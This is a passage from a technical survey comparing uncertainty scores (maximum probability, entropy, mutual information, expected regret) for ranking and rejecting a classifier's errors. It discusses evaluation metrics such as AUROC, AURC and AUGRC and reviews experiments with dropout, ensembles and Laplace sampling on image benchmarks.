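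Defining uncertainty in terms of a decision answers the objection about scale, but it does not correct a wrong set of sampled models. The expected loss in $h[p]$ is calculated from the classifier's own prediction, so if every sampled model is confidently wrong, the best action will appear to have a low loss. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) includes a bias term in the risk to address this, alongside terms for variance and entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to keep the model's uncertainty separate from its performance. They warn that uncertainty alone is not a reliable guide to whether a model can be trusted, and that people who deploy one need to test it against external labels.

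## Which score should rank errors, and how to test it

Suppose someone has to decide whether to accept a classifier's label or pass the input to an expert, and every wrong label does the same harm. We can then use 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. This is enough to determine which score ranks errors best.

### The chance of error

The classifier predicts the class with the highest averaged probability, written $\hat y$. If $p^*_c(x)$ is the true probability of class $c$ at input $x$, the chance of an error there is

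$$e(x)=1-p^*_{\hat y}(x)$$

No score can rank errors better than $e(x)$. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the test inputs. The inputs the classifier gets wrong have density proportional to $p(x)\,e(x)$, and those it gets right have density proportional to $p(x)\,(1-e(x))$. The ratio of the first density to the second is proportional to $e(x)/(1-e(x))$, which rises with $e(x)$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio catches the most errors for any given share of false alarms. These are also the inputs with the highest $e(x)$, so ranking by $e(x)$ gives the highest AUROC.

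We don't know the true probabilities, but if the averaged prediction matches them, $e(x)$ equals $1-\max_c\bar p_c$. In that case, the maximum probability ranks errors as well as any score can, and taking disagreement among the models into account can't improve the ranking.

The averaged prediction does not even have to be correct at every input. If each sampled model is equally likely to be the truth, the expected chance of error is

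$$1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_{t,\hat y}=1-\max_c\bar p_c$$

This holds however much the models disagree. If half of them give 0.99 to "4" and the other half give 0.99 to "9", the classifier has a 50% chance of error, the same as when every model gives 0.5 to each. Accepting the inputs with the highest maximum probability therefore minimises the expected number of errors for any given number of accepted inputs.

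Predictive uncertainty gives the same ranking when there are two classes. With three or more, the ranking can differ, as the earlier comparison with the variation ratio showed, and the difference can be large when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, a prediction that gives 0.9 to one class and spreads the rest evenly over the others has an entropy of 1.016. Entropy therefore ranks it as riskier than an even split between two classes, although its chance of error is 10% rather than 50%.

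For the log loss, the right score is instead entropy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) generalizes this into the criterion that one measure of uncertainty suits a task better than another if using it leads to a lower loss on that task.

### The safest-looking coin flip

Model uncertainty does worse than entropy on this criterion. The classifier gets half of inputs like the smeared digit wrong, but the digit's model uncertainty is zero. A ranking by model uncertainty therefore puts it among the safest inputs, tied with an input for which every model gives one class a probability of 0.99.

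This can make the ranking worse than random. Suppose half the test inputs are smears like this one. On the other inputs, half the models give the first class a probability of 0.9 and the rest give it 0.6. The averaged prediction is 0.75, so the chance of error is 25%, and the model uncertainty is 0.063. Ranking by model uncertainty therefore places the inputs with fewer errors as riskier and has an AUROC of 0.37, compared with 0.63 for ranking by maximum probability.

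Model uncertainty could still help if the averaged prediction misstates the error rate in a way that correlates with disagreement between the models. For example, suppose all the models give the first class 0.75 at some inputs, while at others half give it 0.9 and half give it 0.6. The maximum probability of the averaged prediction is 0.75 in both cases. If the real error rate is 25% where the models agree and 35% where they disagree, only a score based on disagreement can separate the two groups of inputs. With equal numbers of each, model uncertainty has an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the maximum probability, so even a ten-point difference in error rate yields only a small gain.

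The maximum probability can still give the best ranking of errors when it is miscalibrated. Suppose a classifier is wrong 20% of the time when its maximum probability is 0.9. Model disagreement cannot improve the ranking if the error rate at each maximum probability is the same however much the models disagree, and rises as the maximum probability falls.

Ranking errors by model uncertainty also does no harm when label noise is about the same for all inputs, which may be roughly true of clear images with careful labels. Subtracting data uncertainty then removes only a constant, so model uncertainty and predictive uncertainty rank inputs in the same order. Model uncertainty could rank errors better only if the estimated data uncertainty varied for reasons unrelated to errors.

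Disagreement is more useful when a single network makes the predictions and the other models only check it. Suppose the deployed network gives 0.99 to "4" but half the models give 0.99 to "9". The chance of error is 1% according to the network's own maximum probability, but 50% according to the average over all the models. The best score here is one minus the averaged probability of the class that the deployed network chose. Model uncertainty is only a rough substitute, because it can fall as the chance of error rises. If nine models in ten gave 0.99 to "9" and the deployed network was among the few that gave 0.99 to "4", its chance of error would be 89%, but the model uncertainty would be 0.286, less than half its value for the even split.

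### Errors that a better predictor would avoid

The smeared digit causes errors that no amount of training could prevent. To separate these from avoidable errors, let $y^*$ be the class with the highest true probability, which is the best possible prediction. The chance of error splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{1-p^*_{\hat y}}_{\text{chance of error}}=\underbrace{1-p^*_{y^*}}_{\text{unavoidable}}+\underbrace{p^*_{y^*}-p^*_{\hat y}}_{\text{regret}}$$

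Regret is the part of the expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid. When predicting the flip of a coin known to be fair, regret is zero because both guesses are equally good.

The size of the regret depends on the loss. Paplhám and colleagues give the example of a picture whose true probability of being a cat is 0.9, where the model predicts 0.55. The regret is 0.29 nats under the log loss, where it equals the KL divergence from the true distribution to the prediction. It is 0.245 under the Brier loss, which is the squared distance between the prediction and the label. It is zero under the 0/1 loss, because the model still predicts "cat".

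A learner can estimate regret only by averaging over the posterior. Franc and Paplhám (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, derive the result for several losses. For the log loss, the expected regret is the model uncertainty. For the 0/1 loss it is a different quantity:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_c p_{t,c}-\max_c\bar p_c$$

| Sampled models' predictions | Chance of error | Expected regret, 0/1 loss | Model uncertainty |
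|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5/0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 0.99/0.01, half 0.01/0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.637 |
| All 0.99/0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 0.9/0.1, half 0.6/0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.063 |

In the last row, the models disagree about the probability but agree on the label. Learning which model is right would not change the prediction, so the expected regret under the 0/1 loss is zero even though the model uncertainty is positive. Like model uncertainty, these regret estimates miss any mistake that all the models share.

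### When to abstain

In papers on automatic recognition from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain. If abstaining incurs a fixed loss $\varepsilon$ and accepting the label at $x$ incurs an expected loss $e(x)$, the classifier should accept when $e(x)\le\varepsilon$ and abstain otherwise. For a Bayesian classifier, Chow's rule becomes a threshold on $1-\max_c\bar p_c$. With the earlier referral loss of 0.2, the classifier should abstain whenever its maximum probability is below 0.8.

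People often can't assign a loss to abstaining. They may instead want to accept as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate below a limit, or to make as few errors as possible while accepting a fixed share of inputs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) studies both versions alongside Chow's. In all three, the best rule applies a threshold to the same expected loss, though it may have to accept a random fraction of inputs when many share a score. The paper also gives two algorithms that learn a suitable score from labelled examples for any existing classifier, which can help when the classifier's own probabilities are unreliable.

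Franc and Paplhám replace the expected loss in Chow's rule with the expected regret. In their epistemic reject option, the penalty for abstaining is a fixed $\delta$, and the penalty for accepting a label is the regret, which is the classifier's loss minus that of the best possible predictor. The best predictor's loss does not depend on what the classifier predicts, so replacing loss with regret does not change which label the classifier should predict. At each input, the expected penalty is then the expected regret for accepting and $\delta$ for abstaining, so the classifier should abstain when the expected regret exceeds $\delta$.

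In simulated regression with cubic curves, averaged over 3,000 trials, rejecting by expected regret left the lowest regret on the accepted inputs at every training set size. With little data, rejecting by total uncertainty worked nearly as well, because most of the uncertainty was about the curve. With more data, total uncertainty came mostly from noise, and their results diverged. This confirms the theory when the posterior is exact and success is measured by regret, but it does not establish that rejecting by expected regret catches more errors.

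Which of the two rules is better depends on what happens to the rejected inputs. If a doctor sees only the same blurred scan as the classifier and would also be wrong half the time, referring the scan gains nothing, and a rule based on regret correctly leaves it to the classifier. Chow's rule is better if the doctor can order a new scan, because referral then prevents errors.

### Limits on both risk and regret

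Paplhám and colleagues combine the two rules. They ask how to accept as many inputs as possible while keeping the average loss on accepted inputs (the risk) below $r$ and their average regret below $\gamma$. Let $A^*$ be the unavoidable loss at an input, which is the true data uncertainty for the chosen loss, and let $E^*$ be the true regret. Their theorem is that the best rule accepts an input when

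$$(1-\lambda)\,A^*(x)+\lambda\,E^*(x)\le\tau,\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le1$$

The weights follow from a short argument. An accepted input uses up $A^*+E^*-r$ of the risk budget and $E^*-\gamma$ of the regret budget. If $a$ and $b$ are the prices of these budgets, an input is worth accepting when

$$a\,(A^*+E^*-r)+b\,(E^*-\gamma)\le1$$

Collecting terms gives the unavoidable loss $A^*$ the weight $a$ and the regret $E^*$ the weight $a+b$. Regret never gets the smaller weight, because it counts towards both limits, while the unavoidable loss counts only towards the risk limit. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives $E^*$ the weight $\lambda=(a+b)/(2a+b)$. If only the risk limit matters, $b=0$ and $\lambda=\frac12$, which gives Chow's rule. If only the regret limit matters, $a=0$ and $\lambda=1$, which gives the epistemic reject option.

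Suppose a noisy input has an unavoidable loss of 0.4 and no regret, while a second input has an unavoidable loss of 0.1 and a regret of 0.2. With $\lambda=0.5$, their scores are 0.20 and 0.15, so the noisy input ranks first. With $\lambda=0.75$, their scores are 0.10 and 0.175, so the second input, whose loss is partly avoidable, ranks first. The order changes at $\lambda=0.6$.

The theorem gives little support for using model uncertainty to catch errors. Catching errors means limiting the risk, which requires weighting the unavoidable loss and the regret equally. The theorem also applies to the true values of these quantities, and a weighted sum of poor estimates may rank inputs badly. Finally, it assumes that the weighted score has no ties. This often fails under the 0/1 loss, because the regret is zero wherever the classifier picks the best class.

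### Counting pairs

Testing a score involves marking a classifier's predictions on labelled inputs not used in training as right or wrong, then checking whether the wrong ones have higher uncertainty. Some benchmarks instead mark inputs as familiar or unfamiliar. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method meant to catch a classifier's errors should be tested on those errors.

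The following six inputs are invented:

| Input | Maximum probability | Model uncertainty | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | Right |
| B | 0.95 | 0.02 | Right |
| C | 0.90 | 0.04 | Wrong |
| D | 0.75 | 0.05 | Right |
| E | 0.60 | 0.01 | Right |
| F | 0.52 | 0.01 | Wrong |

If every wrong prediction is paired with every right one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong prediction looks more uncertain, with ties counting as half. Two wrong and four right predictions make eight pairs. By maximum probability, F looks more uncertain than all four right predictions, and C more uncertain than A and B, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75. By model uncertainty, C looks more uncertain than A, B and E, and F ties with A and E. The two ties count as one pair, so the AUROC is 4/8, or 0.5.

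The example also shows why every comparison should include the maximum probability. If model uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.8 and the maximum probability of the same averaged prediction had an AUROC of 0.85, there would be no reason to rank errors by model uncertainty, even though 0.8 looks useful on its own.

Rounding can make the maximum probability seem worse at ranking errors than it is. Computers often store numbers with 32 bits, which rounds a probability extremely close to 1 to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions all tie. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to 82% of the predictions of a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) on CIFAR-10. Its maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.949 with 64 bits, 0.859 with 32, and 0.693 with 16, which some people use to save disk space. A smaller convolutional network had an AUROC of 0.937 with either 32 or 64 bits.

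Rounding affects entropy less than the maximum probability, because 32-bit precision is enough to distinguish the very small probabilities of the other classes. Some reported advantages of entropy could therefore be artefacts of rounding. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit precision or rescaling the scores before the softmax.

### Risk and coverage

AUROC is not a direct answer to how many errors remain after the classifier abstains. For that, one accepts the inputs in order of confidence and records the error rate on the accepted ones. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the classifier does not reject, and selective risk as the average loss on that share. For the six inputs, the maximum probability gives this curve:

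| Accepted inputs | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 2/6 | 0 | 0 |
| A–C | 3/6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| A–D | 4/6 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A–E | 5/6 | 1 | 0.20 |
| A–F | 6/6 | 2 | 0.33 |

Rejecting more inputs can raise the risk. Going from five accepted inputs to three raises it from 0.20 to 0.33, because this rejects D and E, which were classified correctly, and keeps C, which was misclassified.

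The average of the last column, 0.186, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. It depends on the number of errors as well as their order. A perfect ranking would put both errors last, for an area of 0.089, and a random one would have an expected area of 0.333. To remove most of the effect of accuracy, one rescales the area so that the perfect ranking gets 0 and the random one gets 1:

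$$\frac{0.186-0.089}{0.333-0.089}=0.40$$

Model uncertainty gets 0.99 on the same six inputs, about as bad as a random order. A good score can still have a normalised area well above 0, because the perfect ranking is built by knowing which predictions were wrong. When the classifier guesses at ten smeared digits, no score computed from the images could predict which guesses will be wrong.

Normalising the area does not completely remove the effect of accuracy. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) compared 84 ImageNet classifiers. For 58 of them, adjusting the confidence score after training improved considerably on the maximum probability. After this adjustment, the normalised areas were much more similar across classifiers, but the more accurate classifiers still tended to rank errors better. The unnormalised area depended almost entirely on accuracy.

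### A few confident errors can dominate the area

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for work on catching errors. Three of the paper's four authors later helped to write a critique of it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that averaging the selective risk gives too much weight to the most confident errors. An error at position $k$ in the order of confidence, among $N$ inputs, contributes

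$$\frac1N\sum_{j=k}^{N}\frac1j$$

With 10,000 inputs, an error at the very top adds about 14 times as much as one in the middle.

They found a real case on CIFAR-10. A classifier with a learned abstention score was more accurate than a dropout network scored by predictive entropy and ranked its errors better, but its AURC was worse. Four of its most confident errors, out of 446 in total, caused the early peaks in its risk curve. For both classifiers, the most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels. Such images are a problem for any test that marks predictions right or wrong, since some of the "errors" are labelling mistakes, but AURC magnifies the problem.

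Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones. The area under this generalised risk curve (AUGRC) has a simple form. With accuracy $q$,

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,q\,(1-q)+\tfrac12(1-q)^2$$

AUGRC is half the probability that two randomly drawn inputs are either both errors, or one error and one correct prediction that has less confidence than the error. Traub and colleagues leave out the half when they describe it in words. For the six inputs, ranking by maximum probability gives an AUGRC of 0.111, and ranking by model uncertainty gives 0.167. An error at the very top of the confidence ranking adds only twice as much to AUGRC as one in the middle. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six data sets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the data sets.

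### Comparing scores across classifiers

If a score requires a different training method, that method also changes which inputs the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the score's AUROC then measures how well it detects a different set of errors. A method could make the classifier worse by adding errors that are easy to detect, and the AUROC would rise.

ConfidNet, for example, trains an additional network to estimate the probability the classifier gives the true class. It had a higher AUROC than the maximum probability of a dropout network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. But dropout improved accuracy, and the dropout network's AURC was slightly lower on CIFAR-10 (0.0052 against 0.0053) and clearly lower on CIFAR-100 (0.067 against 0.073). Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found a similar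 reversal with Dirichlet-output networks on ImageNet. These networks had the best AUROC for detecting errors but lost their lead when the measure was accuracy on the accepted inputs, because they were less accurate overall.

Predictive uncertainty and model uncertainty avoid this difficulty if both come from the same sampled models and the averaged prediction supplies the label. Both scores then have the same errors and the same accuracy $q$ in the formula for AUGRC, so AUGRC and AUROC will always agree on which score is better. An ensemble and a single network can make different errors, so comparing the ensemble's model uncertainty with the network's maximum probability requires reporting the accuracy of both.

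### How certain is the AUROC?

The number of errors usually limits the precision of the test. In the six-input example, if the classifier had been right about C, the AUROC of the maximum probability would be 1 instead of 0.75.

When there are many correct predictions, the AUROC is roughly the share of correct predictions that look less uncertain than a given error, averaged over all errors. If these shares have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval for the AUROC is about ±0.012 with 600 errors and ±0.09 with ten. A classifier with 99% accuracy on 1,000 test images makes ten errors, so a difference of 0.03 in AUROC between two uncertainty scores could easily be due to chance.

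A bootstrap gives a 95% interval for the difference between the two scores' AUROCs. Each repetition draws a sample of test inputs with replacement, as large as the original test set, and computes the difference on that sample. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Using the same sample for both scores cancels much of the noise, because inputs that are hard for one score are usually hard for the other. The bootstrap captures only the variation from the choice of test inputs, so measuring the variation from training also requires retraining the models with other random seeds.

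Traub and colleagues used 500 bootstrap samples for each data set and, in most cases, averaged over five training runs. They applied a significance test to the 500 results and corrected for multiple comparisons. This test makes the differences look more certain than they are, because all the bootstrap samples come from one test set. A difference that arose by chance in that test set tends to reappear in the samples, and drawing enough of them would make almost any difference significant. The spread of the differences across the bootstrap samples is a better guide to how certain they are.

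### Does one score add to the other?

Model uncertainty can have a high AUROC for detecting errors even if it adds no information to predictive uncertainty. It cannot exceed predictive uncertainty, so both are low wherever the averaged prediction is confident, and the classifier gets most of those inputs right. The relevant test is whether model uncertainty helps distinguish errors from correct predictions among inputs with the same maximum predicted probability.

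One simple test is to sort the test inputs into bands by maximum probability, such as 0.70 to 0.75, and compute the AUROC of model uncertainty for detecting errors within each band. Values near 0.5 in every band mean that model uncertainty adds nothing to maximum probability. The bands need to be narrow, or differences in maximum probability within a band will make model uncertainty look useful.

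With enough errors, one can instead combine the scores by fitting a logistic regression that predicts errors from the maximum probability and the model uncertainty. Testing the combination on the same inputs used to fit it would give it an unfair advantage, so half of the held-out inputs are used for fitting and the other half for testing. On the test half, one compares the AUROC of the combination with that of the maximum probability alone and computes a bootstrap interval for the difference.

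With more than two classes, a gain may still not come from disagreement, because model uncertainty can also reflect how many classes are plausible. Repeating the test with data uncertainty in place of model uncertainty helps check this. If the gain is the same, disagreement is probably not the cause.

Paplhám and colleagues run a similar test for the joint limits on risk and regret. They compare the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates with the better single estimate. They find only small gains, even though they choose the weights on the test set, which favours the sum.

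### Ranking and calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 80% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.8. Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good ranking. If a classifier gave 0.52 to every right prediction and 0.51 to every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1, although its probabilities would be far too low for the right predictions and far too high for the wrong ones. If a classifier with 90% accuracy gave 0.9 to every prediction, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

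A method can improve calibration without getting better at ranking errors. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that a last-layer Laplace approximation and temperature scaling, which divides the pre-softmax scores by a constant, greatly improved calibration. Both ranked errors only about as well as an ordinary network did. Jaeger and colleagues advise against judging error detection by the log loss or the Brier loss because both mix calibration with ranking.

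Whether calibration matters depends on how one sets the threshold. A hospital that can send 10% of its scans to a doctor only needs a good ranking, since it can refer the most uncertain tenth. If it instead uses Chow's rule to refer every scan with more than a 20% chance of error, it also needs the probabilities to be right. A classifier that is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence would keep scans it should refer.

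## Experiments on detecting misclassified inputs

In theory, model uncertainty can detect errors better than the maximum probability only where the averaged prediction implies the wrong error rate and disagreement between the models indicates this. Testing whether this happens with trained networks requires computing both scores from the same sampled models.

### An early comparison with dropout

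In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) compared the scores using convolutional image classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They left dropout on at test time, averaged the predictions over multiple passes and ranked the test images by each score.

Besides AUROC, they report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). To draw this curve, one flags inputs in order of decreasing uncertainty. Recall is the share of all errors flagged so far, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are errors. Flagging inputs in random order gives an AUPR equal to the error rate.

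| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.4% | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| AUROC, maximum probability | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.920 |
| AUROC, predictive uncertainty | 0.972 | 0.920 | 0.922 |
| AUROC, model uncertainty | 0.969 | 0.904 | 0.920 |
| AUPR, maximum probability | 0.330 | 0.484 | 0.464 |
| AUPR, predictive uncertainty | 0.290 | 0.455 | 0.435 |
| AUPR, model uncertainty | 0.278 | 0.376 | 0.404 |

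Model uncertainty detected errors far better than chance on every dataset, but it never beat the maximum probability. The two tied in AUROC on SVHN. The gap of 0.003 on MNIST means little, because the 15,000 test images contain only about 60 errors. Moving one error past 18% of the correct predictions in the ranking would change the AUROC by that much. The gap of 0.021 on CIFAR-10 is clearer evidence because there were about 800 errors.

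The AUPR gaps are larger because errors are rare. If a threshold that catches half of the CIFAR-10 errors also flags 5% of the 9,200 correct predictions, it flags 460 correct predictions along with 400 errors. The precision is then only 0.47, although the AUROC could still be above 0.9. Precision is the more useful figure when flagged images are sent to an expert, because it determines how much of the expert's time is spent on images that the classifier got right.

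Malinin and Gales describe MNIST and CIFAR-10 as having little data uncertainty because their classes are distinct. But subtracting the estimated data uncertainty made the ranking worse, so the estimate must have varied between images and been higher on errors. Dropout passes can all be unsure about the same image for reasons unrelated to noisy labels, and the formula then includes this in data uncertainty. Sampling noise may also have contributed, but the paper does not give the number of passes.

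On SVHN, predictive uncertainty had a slightly higher AUROC than the maximum probability. The gap was larger for the plain network without dropout, at 0.918 against 0.901. Part of this advantage could come from the rounding of the most confident predictions, which Jaeger and colleagues described. The AUPR results fit this explanation. AUPR depends mostly on the most uncertain images, where rounding does no harm, and by that measure the plain network's maximum probability did better than its predictive uncertainty, at 0.477 against 0.468.

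Malinin and Gales proposed the prior network, the Dirichlet-output network that trains on OOD examples, and write that it consistently outperformed the other two methods at finding errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their figures support this only in part. On CIFAR-10, the prior network's maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.922, against 0.925 for the dropout network, and its AUROC was also lower on SVHN. The prior network had a higher AUPR on CIFAR-10 (0.527 against 0.484) and MNIST (0.436 against 0.330), but it also made more errors (8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on MNIST), and a higher error rate by itself raises the AUPR.

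The scores ranked in much the same order for the prior network. On MNIST, the maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.990, predictive uncertainty 0.989 and mutual information 0.986. A fourth score, the entropy of the Dirichlet density, is highest when the density is flat. It was the best score for detecting OOD inputs but the worst for detecting errors, where its AUROC was 0.929 on MNIST and 0.909 on CIFAR-10. Malinin and Gales conclude that the maximum probability works best for errors because it relates directly to the predicted class, while the other scores describe the whole distribution.

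### Ensembles of ten networks

Dropout explores only the surroundings of one solution, so these results might reflect dropout more than model uncertainty. In their 2024 paper, Schweighofer and colleagues tested the measures from their grid with deep ensembles, then with two samplers that need less computation. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet whose images they shrank further to 32 by 32 pixels. Each ensemble had ten ResNet-18 networks, and they repeated the experiment five times.

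They also varied which model makes the prediction. The label comes from one fixed network of the ten in the first setting, from the averaged prediction in the second, and from a network drawn at random for each image in the third. Each setting produces different errors, so a score that detects errors in one may not detect them in another.

For selective prediction, they kept the images the classifier was most certain about, varying the share kept from 50% to 100%, and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve, which amounts to the average accuracy over that range, in percent. The last row of the table uses a random order, which leaves the accuracy unchanged on average, so it gives roughly the accuracy of each predictor.

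| Score | One network predicts | The average predicts | A random network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive uncertainty | 88.12 | 90.23 | 88.79 |
| Data uncertainty | 87.95 | 90.11 | 88.63 |
| Model uncertainty | 88.12 | 90.07 | 88.75 |
| Average pairwise divergence | 87.85 | 89.78 | 88.48 |
| Predictive uncertainty plus reverse mutual information | 88.22 | 90.30 | 88.90 |
| Entropy of the one network | 87.50 | 89.20 | 87.61 |
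| Mean divergence from the one network to all ten | 88.23 | 89.17 | 87.73 |
| Random order | 79.67 | 83.02 | 80.53 |

When the average predicts, predictive uncertainty scores 0.16 points higher than model uncertainty, or about 16 fewer errors per 10,000 accepted images. The standard deviations across the five runs were 0.05 and 0.06, so the difference is probably real, but it is much smaller than the 7.2-point difference between predictive uncertainty and a random order. A perfect order would score at most about 97, because a classifier that is wrong 17% of the time must accept some errors once it keeps more than 83% of its inputs. In the other two settings, predictive and model uncertainty differ by 0.04 points or less.

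With ensembles, model uncertainty is a good error score, almost as good as predictive uncertainty. Data uncertainty did just as well (90.11 against 90.07), so model uncertainty is not a special signal of errors. On these images, both parts of the entropy are higher where the classifier is likely to be wrong.

For the averaged prediction, predictive uncertainty plus reverse mutual information scored best, at 90.30. Reverse mutual information is the average divergence from the mean prediction to each model's prediction. It becomes large when some model gives a very low probability to a class that is likely under the mean prediction. If all ten models give the first of two classes a probability of 0.9, the mean prediction has an entropy of 0.325 and the reverse mutual information is zero. If nine models give 0.99 and the tenth gives 0.09, the mean prediction and its entropy are the same, but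 the reverse mutual information is 0.315, so the sum nearly doubles.

The gain of 0.07 points over predictive uncertainty could mean that errors are slightly more common where at least one model's prediction differs from the others. It could also arise because entropy is not the ideal score for errors when there are many classes, and the extra term corrects part of its ranking. A comparison with the maximum probability would help to separate these explanations, but Schweighofer and colleagues did not make one. Their appendix extends the grid to the 0/1 loss, where predictive uncertainty becomes one minus the maximum probability of the average, but the experiments use only the log-loss versions. Their results therefore show that model uncertainty does not beat predictive uncertainty at ranking the ensemble's errors, but not how model uncertainty compares with the maximum probability.

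They also used AUROC to measure how well each score separates errors from correct predictions, and the pattern was the same. Predictive uncertainty plus reverse mutual information did best when the average or a random network predicts, and the mean divergence from the deployed network did best when one fixed network predicts. The order of the scores did not change when they used AUPR, or when they fixed the share of errors caught at 95% and counted false alarms. Two other architectures, DenseNet-169 and RegNet-Y, gave consistent results. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods scored within 0.014 AUROC of a plain network.

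### When only one network makes the prediction

The best score depends on which network makes the prediction. In the earlier example, the deployed network gives 0.99 to "4" while the other nine in ten give 0.99 to "9". Its chance of error is 89%, but if one of the nine were deployed instead, the chance would be only 11%. Predictive uncertainty and model uncertainty are the same in both cases, because neither depends on which network supplied the label.

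The mean divergence from the deployed network to the others does distinguish the two cases. The divergence between two opposed networks here is 4.50 nats, so the mean is 0.45 nats if one of the ten is opposed to the deployed network and 4.05 nats if nine are.

This explains why the divergence scored higher, but the benefit was small. When one network predicts, the divergence scored 88.23, compared with 88.12 each for predictive and model uncertainty, and the standard deviations across runs were about 0.1. The deployed network is presumably seldom alone in a confident answer. When the members disagree, it is usually unsure too or in the majority.

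Using the wrong score for the averaged prediction hurts error detection more. The entropy of one network ranked the ensemble's errors about a point worse than the entropy of the average (89.20 against 90.23). The ensemble corrects many of that network's mistakes, so the network's entropy partly reflects errors that the ensemble doesn't make.

Two networks are enough to detect errors reasonably well. When one network predicts, its divergence from a single other member scored 87.30. Its gain over a random order was 90% of the gain that predictive uncertainty achieved with all ten networks.

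But anyone who runs all ten networks should use their average as the prediction. Doing so raises the area from 88.1 to 90.2, while the choice between reasonable scores changes it by 0.1 or 0.2 points. Most of the gain comes from the average's higher accuracy, not from a better ranking.

### Samples around one network

Schweighofer and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten samples from a last-layer Laplace approximation and with ten dropout passes. The table shows the results for classifying inputs with the average prediction. For the ensemble, the "original network" is the first member; for Laplace, it is the trained network at the centre of the Gaussian; and for dropout, it is the network with dropout switched off.

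| Score | Ensemble | Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive uncertainty | 90.23 | 86.96 | 86.97 |
| Data uncertainty | 90.11 | 86.83 | 86.94 |
| Model uncertainty | 90.07 | 86.37 | 85.77 |
| Entropy of the original network | 89.20 | 87.35 | 87.24 |
| Best measure in the grid | 90.30 | 87.44 | 87.42 |
| Random order | 83.02 | 79.36 | 79.30 |

Model uncertainty detects errors less well than predictive uncertainty, and the gap is larger for samplers that need less compute. It is 0.16 points for ensembles, 0.59 for Laplace and 1.20 for dropout. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 result of Malinin and Gales, and it suggests that mutual information's poor reputation as an error score is partly due to dropout.

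More surprisingly, the entropy of the original network, which needs no sampling, ranked errors better than predictive uncertainty did with Laplace and dropout, even though the errors were those of the averaged prediction. Its area was higher than that of model uncertainty by 1.0 point with Laplace and 1.5 points with dropout. The best measures in the grid add a divergence between the original network and the samples to this entropy. This raised the area by another 0.09 points for Laplace, which is less than the variation between runs, and 0.18 points for dropout.

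Schweighofer and colleagues' explanation is that local samplers measure how sensitive the output is around the original network, so that network dominates everything computed from the samples, whereas no single member dominates an ensemble. The accuracies are consistent with this. A randomly drawn Laplace sample was right on 76.6% of the images, compared with 79.7% for the original network, and a single dropout pass on 76.4%, compared with 78.8%. Averaging the samples raised accuracy to 79.3% with dropout, above the original network, but only to 79.4% with Laplace, slightly below it. They note that this shortfall may be a limitation of the particular Laplace method.

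A simple calculation shows what disagreement between such copies measures. Suppose the original network gives the first of two classes the probability $p$, and sampling adds noise with standard deviation $s$ to the difference between the two scores that go into the softmax. A small change in that difference changes the probability at the rate $p(1-p)$, so the variance of the probability is about $s^2p^2(1-p)^2$. Putting this into the variance approximation for mutual information gives

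$$I(y;\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,s^2p^2(1-p)^2\Big(\frac1p+\frac1{1-p}\Big)=\tfrac12\,s^2\,p(1-p)$$

If $s$ is the same for every input, model uncertainty ranks inputs in the same order as the original network's maximum probability. It then detects errors well, but only because the maximum probability does. It can do better than the maximum probability only if, among inputs with the same maximum probability, $s$ is larger for those the network misclassifies. If $s$ varies for other reasons, the ranking gets worse.

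Even with a constant $s$, ten samples are too few to reproduce the order reliably. A variance estimated from ten independent draws has a relative standard error of about 47%. For $p=0.9$ and $p=0.8$, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 and 0.16, and independent noise in the two estimates would reverse their order about one time in five. The entropy of the original network does not have this sampling noise. Real classifiers have more classes and larger perturbations than this calculation assumes, but sampling noise probably accounts for part of the gap.

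### Disagreement and human doubt about radio galaxies

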